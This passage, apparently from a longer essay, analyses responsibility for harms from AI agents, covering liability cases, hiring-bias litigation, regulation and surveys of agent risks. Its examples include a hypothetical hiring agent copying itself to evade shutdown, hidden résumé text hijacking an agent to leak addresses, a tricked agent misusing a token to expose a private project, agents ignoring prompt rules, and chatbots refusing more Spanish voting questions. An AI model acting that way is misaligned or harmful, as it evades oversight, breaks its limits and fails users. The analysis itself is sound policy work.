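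The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's description of Air Canada's argument, not the airline's own, and the airline never explained why it thought it should not be liable. Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped much, because a company is usually responsible for what its agents tell customers on its behalf. The ruling is also narrower than its fame suggests. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* explains that the customer won because he met the test for negligent misrepresentation, which includes a failure to take reasonable care. The award was 812.02 Canadian dollars, and decisions of this small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts. The chatbot only supplied text, so the case did not address who is responsible when software acts.

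In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a lawsuit over hiring software, the legal idea of an agent extended responsibility. American discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024, the federal court for the Northern District of California allowed part of Derek Mobley's claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* quotes the court's reasoning that an employer cannot "escape liability for discrimination by delegating" traditional functions such as hiring to a third party. The third party can be liable too. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), employers had allegedly delegated functions to Workday that included rejecting candidates and moving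 them forward.

The agent in that ruling is Workday the company, not its software, so the court did not need to decide whether a program can have agency. It asked what work the employers had handed over, and to whom. It also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, as Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* explains, and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The claim of disparate impact survived. Such a claim alleges that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and it suits software rather well because it does not require proof of intent.

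The case is ongoing, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated. In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In November, Workday asked her to break up the group that had joined the age discrimination claim, which would leave its members to sue individually. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

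Bot Mutiny reports that Workday defends itself by saying that two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. This defence would make other companies responsible, not the AI, and Workday can make it without calling anything an agent.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. An applicant rejected by the hiring agent would still have to prove her case, but the employer could not defeat it by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The law rules out autonomy as an excuse without taking a position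 on whether software has agency, which is close to the separation that Chan and colleagues propose.

Connecticut has a similar rule for employment. Since October 1, 2026, it has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. The two laws suggest that legislators took the "AI did it" defence seriously enough to rule it out, although they may have acted before it became common.

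### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In these cases there was at least a company to sue. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines could create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly take the blame. As *Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) summarises the idea, autonomous systems make decisions that even their manufacturers cannot reliably predict, so the usual grounds for moral or legal liability are missing. Its example is a software travel agent that books a non-refundable flight or a hotel in a dangerous neighbourhood. The developer can point out that the software acted at the user's request, and the user can reply that nobody could have followed its reasoning.

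Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a small child. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers who gave the robot the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. This is convincing for the dog, because anyone could foresee that a heavy toy moving fast indoors might hit a child, even without predicting the gallop. The reply works for many AI agents too. The maker of the hiring assistant can predict that some letters will be wrong, even though it cannot predict which, and it can make them easy to withdraw.

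An agent could still cause harm of a kind that no careful person would have expected. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the person in charge should answer even for this harm, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. She would have to explain what happened and respond to the people affected, but not accept guilt. The law can also make a company pay for harm without proof of fault, as it often does with defective products. Measures like these can compensate victims, but they do not show that anyone was guilty, and sometimes it seems that no one was.

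A more common problem may be that too many people are involved. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) describes a company that takes a model from one developer, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. European law divides duties between the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it. Osmond and Jego argue that this division no longer fits because the company has so greatly changed what the system can do. Each party made a choice that contributed to the result, and each can blame the others.

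When responsibility is spread this widely, the blame can fall on whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, while the company and its technology largely escape it. Mukherjee and Chang summarise her example of a self-driving car whose human occupant is blamed for a crash despite having little real authority over the vehicle.

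The recruiter who passed on an AI agent's choices "almost blindly" could end up in that position. If the choices turned out to be discriminatory, the employer could say that a human had approved each one. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, warns against using employees as "liability buffers for poorly designed systems", formally responsible but powerless in practice. This arrangement is also a safety problem, because a reviewer who approves everything won't catch the agent's mistakes.

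The moral crumple zone complicates the critics' case, because here the blame falls on a human. Repeating that people, not machines, are responsible would not help the recruiter, and her employer might welcome it. We also need to know which people had the authority, the information and the time to prevent the harm. A recruiter with 400 approvals to finish before lunch probably had none of these, while the manager who set the quota had at least the authority.

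### When the word hides responsibility and when it helps

Calling software an agent hides who is responsible when the explanation stops at the agent. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from August 2026, comes close to this by giving the AI agent "the ultimate responsibility to shield the end user from harm" and the job of cleaning up any mess involving others. The paper also describes the agent as a proxy for its designer's intent, but a reader who misses that description will take the program to be the responsible party, even though it cannot pay damages or apologise.

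Official language can have the same effect. Osmond and Jego examined eleven legal, policy and industry frameworks and criticised Britain's data protection regulator for warning that an agentic system's purposes might be "too wide". They argue that an agent's reach depends on the instructions and tools that people give it, so if it opens personal data it does not need, a developer failed to restrict its access. They conclude that badly worded definitions will shift liability towards parties who do not control the risk. This is a reasonable prediction, but it is based on the wording of the documents, not on court decisions.

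Avoiding the word "agent" does not ensure that readers can see who is responsible. Timaite and Castelle note that the passive voice makes it easy in English to obscure who did something. "Your application was rejected" mentions no agent, human or artificial, and gives the applicant even less information than "our agent rejected your application". Rehak's preferred word, "tool", can also obscure who is responsible. A vendor that says it only sells a tool may be trying to pass all the responsibility to the customer.

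The word "agent" helps when it prompts people to ask whom the agent acts for, what that person or organisation authorised, and how closely they supervised the work. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) recommends that software teams answer these questions in writing before they deploy an agent. The teams would justify using an agent rather than something simpler, then specify what it may do and how much oversight it needs. After an accident, the document would show who had agreed to what.

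For the version of the hiring assistant that acts on its own, the record would show which manager allowed the software to send rejections without review and what the vendor had told her about its error rate. If the vendor had hidden a known fault, much of the responsibility would move to the vendor. If the manager had ignored a warning, it would stay with her and the employer. The recruiter who finds the interviews on her calendar would bear little responsibility unless someone had given her the power to stop the rejections and the time to read them.

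## Does talk of agents draw attention away from bias and errors?

Somebody has to test the hiring assistant's scores to find out whether they are fair to older applicants, because even a complete record of who authorised the assistant would not show this. Critics of AI hype worry that exciting or frightening talk about what AI might do next leaves too few people interested in such testing.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna raise this worry in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which ran in the print magazine as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They list harms that AI already causes or makes easier, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse AI companies of publishing research that steers regulators towards "imaginary scenarios",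 by which they mean scenarios of human extinction. One of their main examples is the 2023 statement in which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and hundreds of industry leaders compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

In *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan policy brief for public service organisations, Coyne (2026) argues that attention to the most extreme long-term consequences of AI, good and bad, obscures the smaller problems that already affect people. Her examples are discriminatory or mistaken results from predictive software in hiring, lending, child welfare and health insurance. She criticises AI hype in general, especially about artificial general intelligence (AI that could equal people at everything).

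Neither piece mentions agents, and it is not obvious that the argument extends to them. Extinction is a forecast, but an employer could already run an agent that rejects job applicants, and a journalist who investigates it may well find biased scores. Both pieces also treat handing work over to machines as a present concern. Bender and Hanna want policymakers to study "the harms caused by delegating authority to automated systems", and Coyne tells buyers to ask how much extra labour rigorous human oversight would take. But companies spend a lot of money advertising agents, so if talk of agents does distract people, it may do so more effectively than talk of extinction.

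The complaint combines four claims, which need different evidence:

- public concern: people who hear about agents worry less about bias and errors
- research: people who would have studied bias and errors study agents instead
- money: funders and companies spend on agents what they would have spent on reducing bias and errors
- law: legislators delay or weaken rules against present harms because they are thinking about agents

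All four are about cause and effect. Talk of agents distracts from bias only if bias gets less attention than it would have if nobody had talked about agents. Agents may get a great deal of attention, and bias too little, without one causing the other.

### Public concern

The most direct evidence on public concern comes from experiments with stories about extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 3,000 split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

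Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

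The extinction headlines did change some opinions. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If people have a limited supply of worry, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. Mostly they did not:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
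|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and it corrects for making many comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the only clear effect on immediate harms goes against the distraction claim. After reading about extinction, people in the first study thought AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harms.

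Only the drop of 0.42 points in the second study looks like distraction, and it narrowly misses the threshold. The third study did not reproduce the drop. It deserves more weight because it was larger and asked each participant to rate every statement, whereas the earlier studies asked each participant to rate only one. A small effect on perceived impact is still possible.

Reading five headlines once is a weak imitation of years of news coverage. The ratings also let participants express high concern about every risk, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have time for only so many hearings. The headlines were about extinction, and few people had used an agent when the experiments took place, the last of them four months before LinkedIn released its hiring agents.

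Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the study supports. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay by a commentator who takes existential risk seriously, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on making AI seem human, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutions, which must divide funding, expertise and regulators' time, behave the same way.

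A closer test for agents would replace the extinction headlines with stories about an assistant that spends its owner's money, then make participants choose which problem a regulator should tackle first. The results might well differ. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They find that concern rises when a message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs, strained relationships or poor mental health. If so, talk of extinction would be rather unlikely to draw attention away from other problems. Stories about agents could draw more attention because many are about jobs, but someone who worries about losing a job to an agent is already worrying about a nearby harm.

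People also disagree about what counts as a distraction, because that depends on how likely they think the other danger is. Bender and Hanna call the idea of all-powerful machines destroying humanity a "fantasy", so they see any attention to it as wasted. Someone who gives it a 5% chance will disagree, however much they care about discrimination. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly over causes and forecasts. Two of the guests, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

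The finding by Koçak and colleagues suggests why appeals to care more about present harms rarely settle the argument. However, podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the researchers did not test whether anyone was distracted. Agents should be easier to discuss than extinction because anyone with access to an agent's records can count the mistakes it has already made.

### Research and money

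Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took the distraction argument apart premise by premise. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies frame public debate around future risks.
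4. It leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

A further premise is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

They reply that investment and worry may have a common cause. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simplest explanation is ChatGPT, which impressed investors and alarmed other people. They add that some of the new money could pay for work on present problems. They also doubt that companies consistently steer debate towards the future. A company that wants to protect its brand has good reason to care about errors that customers can see. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from Google's Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and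 the company took the feature offline.

Errors in hiring software are much harder to see than errors in generated images. A rejected applicant does not know how the software scored everyone else, so public embarrassment will probably do less to improve a hiring product than it did for an image generator.

Swoboda and colleagues also point to search trends and to continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics. This is decent evidence that interest in present harms did not collapse, but it does not show whether interest would have been higher without the talk of extinction, as the distraction claim implies. The researchers concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might work on cleaning a model's training data, while someone worried about existential risk might consider that ineffective. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future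 of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and has a stake in this question, as the critics do.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who picked the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. If everyone had chosen at random, each area would have received 12.5%, so even the leading concern got only about twice that, and no single area dominated. But experts don't always work on what worries them most. A researcher who worries about disinformation may still apply for a grant to study agents because that is what a funder wants.

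Bender and Hanna's complaint about research funding is mostly about who provides it. They argue that too many AI publications come from corporate laboratories or from academic groups that depend heavily on industry money. Industry funding could distort research on any subject, including bias, so their complaint does not by itself support the claim that one topic crowds out another.

Distraction is also hard to measure by counting papers or grants, because one study can be about both agents and bias, such as a study of whether a hiring agent rejects older applicants more often. If a researcher switches from studying hiring software that scores applicants to studying agents that act on applications, a count of titles might show less research on bias even though she is still measuring discrimination. Chan and colleagues' work on agency, presented at a fairness conference, would be just as hard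 to classify. A useful count would have to record the harms each project examined as well as the technology.

Trade-offs are easier to find inside a company. Suppose a team has one month before release to test the version that can act, and must divide that time between checking the scores for bias and checking whether text hidden in a résumé could take control of the mailbox. The second check takes time from the first. But the company chose to add the mailbox and to allow only a month, so it is partly responsible for the shortage of time.

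### The European delay

European legislators recently postponed rules on the kind of harm that critics say people neglect. The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The requirements cover matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them for these uses by 16 months, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

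A critic could find it suspicious that the rules for hiring software were delayed while those for general-purpose AI models, the technology that gets most of the publicity, took effect on time. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the delay, notes that the Act's obligations for general-purpose models already applied.

Officially, the date changed because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Legislators feared that applying the duties anyway would greatly increase costs. The Commission also wanted to make Europe more competitive, and it estimated that its whole package of changes could save between €297 million and €433 million. The 47 introductory paragraphs that explain the reasons for the regulation do not mention agents. "Agentic AI" does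 appear in an annex, as an example of "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but that is poor evidence that legislators were thinking about agents when they changed the date.

The official reasons for the delay may be incomplete. Perhaps the standards would have been ready if officials had cared more about discrimination and less about fashionable technology, but showing this would require evidence that work on agents took staff or time from the standards. Late paperwork and companies' wish to avoid costs explain the delay well enough without it. Correcting the hype about agents would not have produced the standards any sooner, so it would not have helped job applicants.

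The regulation also dealt with some present harms, which suggests that legislators had not lost interest in them. It banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026. It also gave more companies a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias.

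For some hiring products, the effects of the delay could last much longer than 16 months. A system already on the market before the new date will have to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore start selling a hiring product in November 2027 and continue to sell the same design without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Because human oversight is among the postponed duties, the delay should trouble safety researchers as much as critics of biased software.

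### Rules by use and rules by autonomy

The European duties for hiring software depend on its purpose. They would cover both versions of the hiring assistant, because a biased score can keep someone from getting a job whether a person or a program sends the letter. Other rules depend on how powerful the model is or how much a person checks its output.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Swoboda and colleagues report that he feared it would burden the state's AI companies. He also argued that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which could be just as disruptive. Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content, which Swoboda and colleagues take as a sign that politicians can deal with present harms while considering future ones. His decisions are only one example, but his objection about smaller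 models applies well to hiring, where a small model that only ranks résumés can discriminate against thousands of people.

The EU had a rule that depends on autonomy before the current enthusiasm for agents. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with some exceptions. It addresses decisions such as an automatic rejection by the acting version. It would normally not cover the scoring version if a recruiter really made the decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, the rule might cover the scoring version if a recruiter approved the software's choices "almost blindly".

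| What triggers the rule | Example | Scoring version | Acting version | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | EU duties for AI in employment | Covered | Covered | Harmful uses that are not on the list |
| Size or capability of the model | The bill Newsom vetoed | Affected only if the underlying model is large enough | Affected only if the underlying model is large enough | Harm from small models |
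| Autonomy | Article 22 | Usually outside if a recruiter really decides | Covered when it rejects people automatically | Bad advice that a person follows |

A legislature can adopt all three kinds of rule, and the EU already combines them to some extent. But the people who draft and enforce the rules have limited time. If a government had time for only one kind and chose a rule based on autonomy, it would not address much of what Bender, Hanna and Coyne complain about.

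### Wrong answers about voting

One such harm is bad advice about voting. A chatbot that only answers questions can still cause a voter to miss the registration deadline by giving the wrong date.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test. The researchers asked the products popular questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an inaccurate or outdated factual claim. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into, for example, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

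About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or old information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude and Copilot together accounted for three quarters of the clear errors. Gardner reports that a voter's choice of product made more difference than the choice of question.

The products refused to answer, produced an error or gave no answer for 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This worse service for Spanish speakers is a fairly clear case of the unequal treatment that critics of AI have described for years, although a refusal is safer than a wrong date.

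Other tests in 2026 also found frequent errors. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) judged that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could meaningfully mislead voters. In two answers, the model Muse Spark gave the election date as November 4, a day late. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The percentages are not comparable, because the researchers asked different questions and counted different faults.

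These results support the critics' view that ordinary errors remain a serious problem in products that millions of people use. They do not show that talk of agents caused the errors or kept anyone from noticing them. ISD and Gardner published their findings in the same autumn that Meta and OpenAI were promoting personal agents. Gardner proposes that AI systems that cannot get simple facts right should not supply them. Such a rule would depend on how a system is used, and it would apply equally to a chatbot that tells a voter the wrong date and an agent that puts that date in her calendar.

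## Are the harms of agents new, or older harms made larger?

An agent that puts the wrong election date in a voter's calendar makes the same mistake as a chatbot that tells her the wrong date. But she can look up the chatbot's answer before she relies on it, and she may not notice the calendar entry until it is too late to vote. Some people would call this a new risk, and others would call it an old error with a worse result. They can agree about everything that happened, because "new" has at least four meanings in this debate:

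- a new kind of harm, which could not occur without the property in question. If the hiring assistant copied itself to another computer when a manager tried to shut it down, the employer would have a problem that the scoring version could never cause.
- a new route to a known harm. A line hidden in a résumé might make the assistant email other applicants' addresses to a stranger. Companies have always leaked addresses, but not because a job applicant typed a sentence in white text.
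- a large change in scale or speed, such as 2,900 unchecked rejection letters in one night.
- a harm that people have only just noticed. An employer that tests its first AI agent for bias might discover that its older ranking software has marked down people with career breaks for years.

The same harm can be new in several of these ways at once.

### How people talk past each other

Staufer and colleagues write that acting in the world "presents new risks". Their example, an agent that hacks websites, is a new way to commit an old crime. A critic could reply that hacking is decades old, but that shows only that the kind of harm is familiar.

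The confusion matters most when people decide what to do. A password on the applicant database doesn't protect against a program that already has the password and follows a stranger's instructions, so a critic would be wrong to conclude that existing safeguards are enough because the harm is old. Experience with older software still helps, although a safety researcher might conclude otherwise. The tests that would find biased scores in the scoring version would also find them in the acting version.

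Companies that sell products for managing the risks of agents describe them both as older risks made larger and as new ones. IBM's *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI* states that agentic AI "amplifies all the risks" of earlier AI, because more autonomy means less human interaction. OWASP (2025), an open community of software security specialists, announced its list of agentic risks by quoting one of the project's leaders on "a fundamentally new threshold of security challenges". Several of the companies that praised the list in the announcement sell security products. Both descriptions are good for business, so we can't learn much from either without an account of what has changed.

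Agents can look familiar or unprecedented depending on whether people compare them with ordinary software or with chatbots, because they combine software's ability to act with a chatbot's flexibility. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, call the risks of acting "qualitatively different" from those of producing text. They point out that nobody can filter an email after an agent has sent it, that harm can build up over a ten-step plan, and that an agent's actions change the surroundings it later responds to. These are real differences from a chatbot, but ordinary programs have sent emails and deleted files for decades, and a thermostat responds to a room it has just heated.

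### What developers at IBM worried about

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers who build AI agents on different product teams at IBM, for about an hour each. All had worked on reducing risks in an agent with a user-facing product, most often in customer support or information technology. The developers discussed recent concerns, ranked five risks relevant to their product, and mapped the causes and consequences of one risk they had tried to reduce.

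Lee and colleagues then compared the developers' concerns with IBM's own catalogue of AI risks, which the company built from earlier research, real examples and expert advice (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, *AI Risk Atlas*, 2025). Lee and colleagues found ten agentic risks, three of which the catalogue did not fully capture.

| Risk | Developers who raised it, of 35 | Fully captured by IBM's catalogue? |
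|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate models | 19 | Yes |
| Actions nobody can explain or trace | 16 | Yes |
| Leaks of personal or confidential information | 14 | Yes |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 | Yes |
| Agents breaking their policies | 8 | No |
| Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 | Yes |
| Unclear accountability for actions | 8 | Yes |
| Compounding errors | 7 | No |
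| Compounding latency (delay) | 4 | No |
| Unauthorised use of the agent | 3 | Yes |

The policy violations come closest to being new. In these products, a policy is typically a written instruction in the prompt, such as a ban on sharing certain information with outside tools. One developer complained that because agents could break such rules, "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". A conventional program does not ignore a correctly coded access rule, but chatbots can disregard written instructions, and employees often disregard company policy. Agents add a new way for unauthorised actions to happen, because an agent that disregards a written instruction can also act against it.

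Li and colleagues describe a version of this problem that can occur without an attacker. When an agent's prompt becomes too long, the software may replace part of it with a summary. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the agent continues without that rule. People forget instructions too, but an employer would not normally expect a new employee to forget one because of how much she had read that morning.

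Compounding errors are failures that accumulate as work passes through several models, tools or agents. One developer explained the problem as "multiple agents, so multiple points of failure". Lee and colleagues acknowledge that errors in generative AI are not new, but report that developers thought agents made them more frequent and intense, which is a change in scale. Compounding latency may ruin a product, but it is even less of a new harm, since every extra step in a process can add to the wait.

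So none of the three is a new kind of harm. Their incomplete coverage shows only that the catalogue had gaps. Even policy violations were only partly missing, because the catalogue already had an entry for "misaligned actions", which includes actions that conflict with guidelines and policies. Conversely, a harm already on the list can still be new in kind.

In February 2025, IBM's *AI risk atlas* (2025) labelled risks as traditional, amplified by generative AI, or new with it. By May, its entry *AI agents' impact on human agency risk for AI* (2025) carried the label "Amplified by agentic AI". These labels are more informative than a count of new entries, but "amplified" can still mean either a new route to harm or a larger version of an old one.

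The interviews are limited because they show what developers at one company thought about, not how often anything went wrong, and because two of the researchers had also worked on IBM's catalogue. Developers paid more attention to risks that threatened their product than to wider harms such as job losses. Discrimination is not among the ten risks, although the questionnaire listed "discriminatory actions" as an option for developers who chose fairness as a main concern. A rejected applicant is usually not the customer, so a list of developers' worries may leave out what matters most to her.

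Eight of the developers' teams were still arguing about what agents could realistically do, and one developer described the job as "trying to dispel what is hype and what is actually useful". Hype therefore made the real risks harder to find, which supports the critics. But the developers' remedies count against the view that agents are only a new label. Fifteen limited how far their agents could adapt, for example by fixing their actions or responses in advance, and seven required a person to confirm or revise what the agent did. One replaced an adaptable agent with a "predefined workflow". Developers would have little reason to give up useful features unless they thought those features contributed to the risk. Lee and colleagues did not measure how well the remedies worked, and many developers said they lacked good ways to find out.

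### Where risk lists put agents

The main lists of AI risks disagree on where to put the harms of agents, mostly because they sort risks for different purposes. If agents brought a clearly separate set of harms, we might expect the lists to agree.

The two editions of the AI Agent Index treat agents as having both inherited and added risks, as do Mitchell and colleagues, who rated how autonomy affects fourteen values. Besides direct harm, Casper and colleagues include the risks that people will come to depend on agents for long tasks and that large platforms will use agents to influence their users and the businesses those users deal with. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues recorded only features specific to the agent and left out those of the underlying model. This makes sense for an index of agents, but an employer could read an entire entry without learning whether the model's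 scores are biased. Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. If the added risks are real, tests of the model alone will miss some of them.

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, gives agents their own risk category. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) define it as covering risks from systems that plan, use tools and carry out several steps with reduced human involvement. They would check a résumé screener for problems with bias, privacy, governance and transparency, but not for agentic risks. The version of the hiring assistant that acts would presumably need both sets of checks.

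The taxonomy by Galdon Clavell and colleagues also separates risks from mechanisms, the concrete ways a risk appears. For example, worse outcomes for a protected group are a risk, and a design that excludes people with disabilities is one mechanism. By this standard, some of their own examples of agentic risk look more like mechanisms. An agent with permission to delete files might interpret an instruction too broadly, but losing files is an old harm. The researchers still have a practical reason to list such cases separately, because they create a new entry when a risk needs its own test, and an auditor has to test what an agent deletes even if the harm is old.

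They also find a "governance gap", since the binding rules they examined date from before agents were widely used or from when agents first appeared. This shows that legislators did not have agents in mind, but their rules can still apply to agents, as the European duties for hiring software will cover hiring agents. The size of the gap also depends on how they match categories. They record no match between their agentic category and the MIT AI Risk Repository, although both have an entry for risks from multiple agents.

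*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them by effect into seven domains and 24 subdomains. No domain is specific to agents, so the repository groups discrimination by an agent with other discrimination, and leaks by an agent with other leaks. The closest category is the subdomain for multi-agent risks, which appeared in only 7% of the frameworks. Stephen Casper worked on both the repository and the AI Agent Index, and the two are compatible because the repository sorts harms by what happens to people, while the Index describes what agents add.

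OWASP has a separate list of ten agentic risks, including hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and rogue agents. It still publishes a list for applications built on language models, and the two overlap. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) presents the agentic list alongside the 2025 language-model list, which already included prompt injection and "excessive agency". Excessive agency is now third on the updated language-model list, according to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026).

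Sotiropoulos presents the abuse of identity and access controls as a novel agentic risk, but the same slide lists "privilege escalation", or gaining more access than one should have, under traditional cybersecurity. In his example, a programming agent's password-like token reaches a second agent that should have less access. An attacker sends the second agent a request, and it uses the token to make a private project public. Sotiropoulos calls the second agent a "confused deputy", meaning a program tricked into misusing its authority. Security specialists used the term long before language models. The mishandling of the token may be new, but exposing a private project is not a new kind of harm.

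### Bias across several stages

A worked example shows how easy it is to credit autonomy with an effect that has another cause. Suppose the acting version of the hiring assistant screens résumés, scores applicants' written answers and then picks people to interview. At every stage, 90% of group A and 80% of group B pass. If each group starts with 1,000 applicants, the numbers fall like this:

| Stage completed | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | B's pass rate divided by A's |
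|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 900 | 800 | 0.89 |
| Written answers | 810 | 640 | 0.79 |
| Interview selection | 729 | 512 | 0.70 |

The final pass rates are 72.9% and 51.2%. Under the US four-fifths guideline, a pass-rate ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination, though not proof of it. Each stage has a ratio of 0.89, but the combined ratio falls below 0.80 after two stages, so an auditor who tested the stages separately would miss the problem.

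The compounding comes from having several stages, not from the agents' autonomy. Three simple filters or three recruiters with the same pass rates would produce the same result.

Autonomy can still add to the harm if it removes a person who would have corrected some decisions. If a recruiter reviewed the rejections at each stage and reinstated enough people to raise group B's pass rate from 80% to 85%, about 61.4% of the group would get through every stage. The final ratio would then be 0.84, above the guideline. A prejudiced recruiter could make the ratio worse, and one who approved every rejection would leave it at 0.70.

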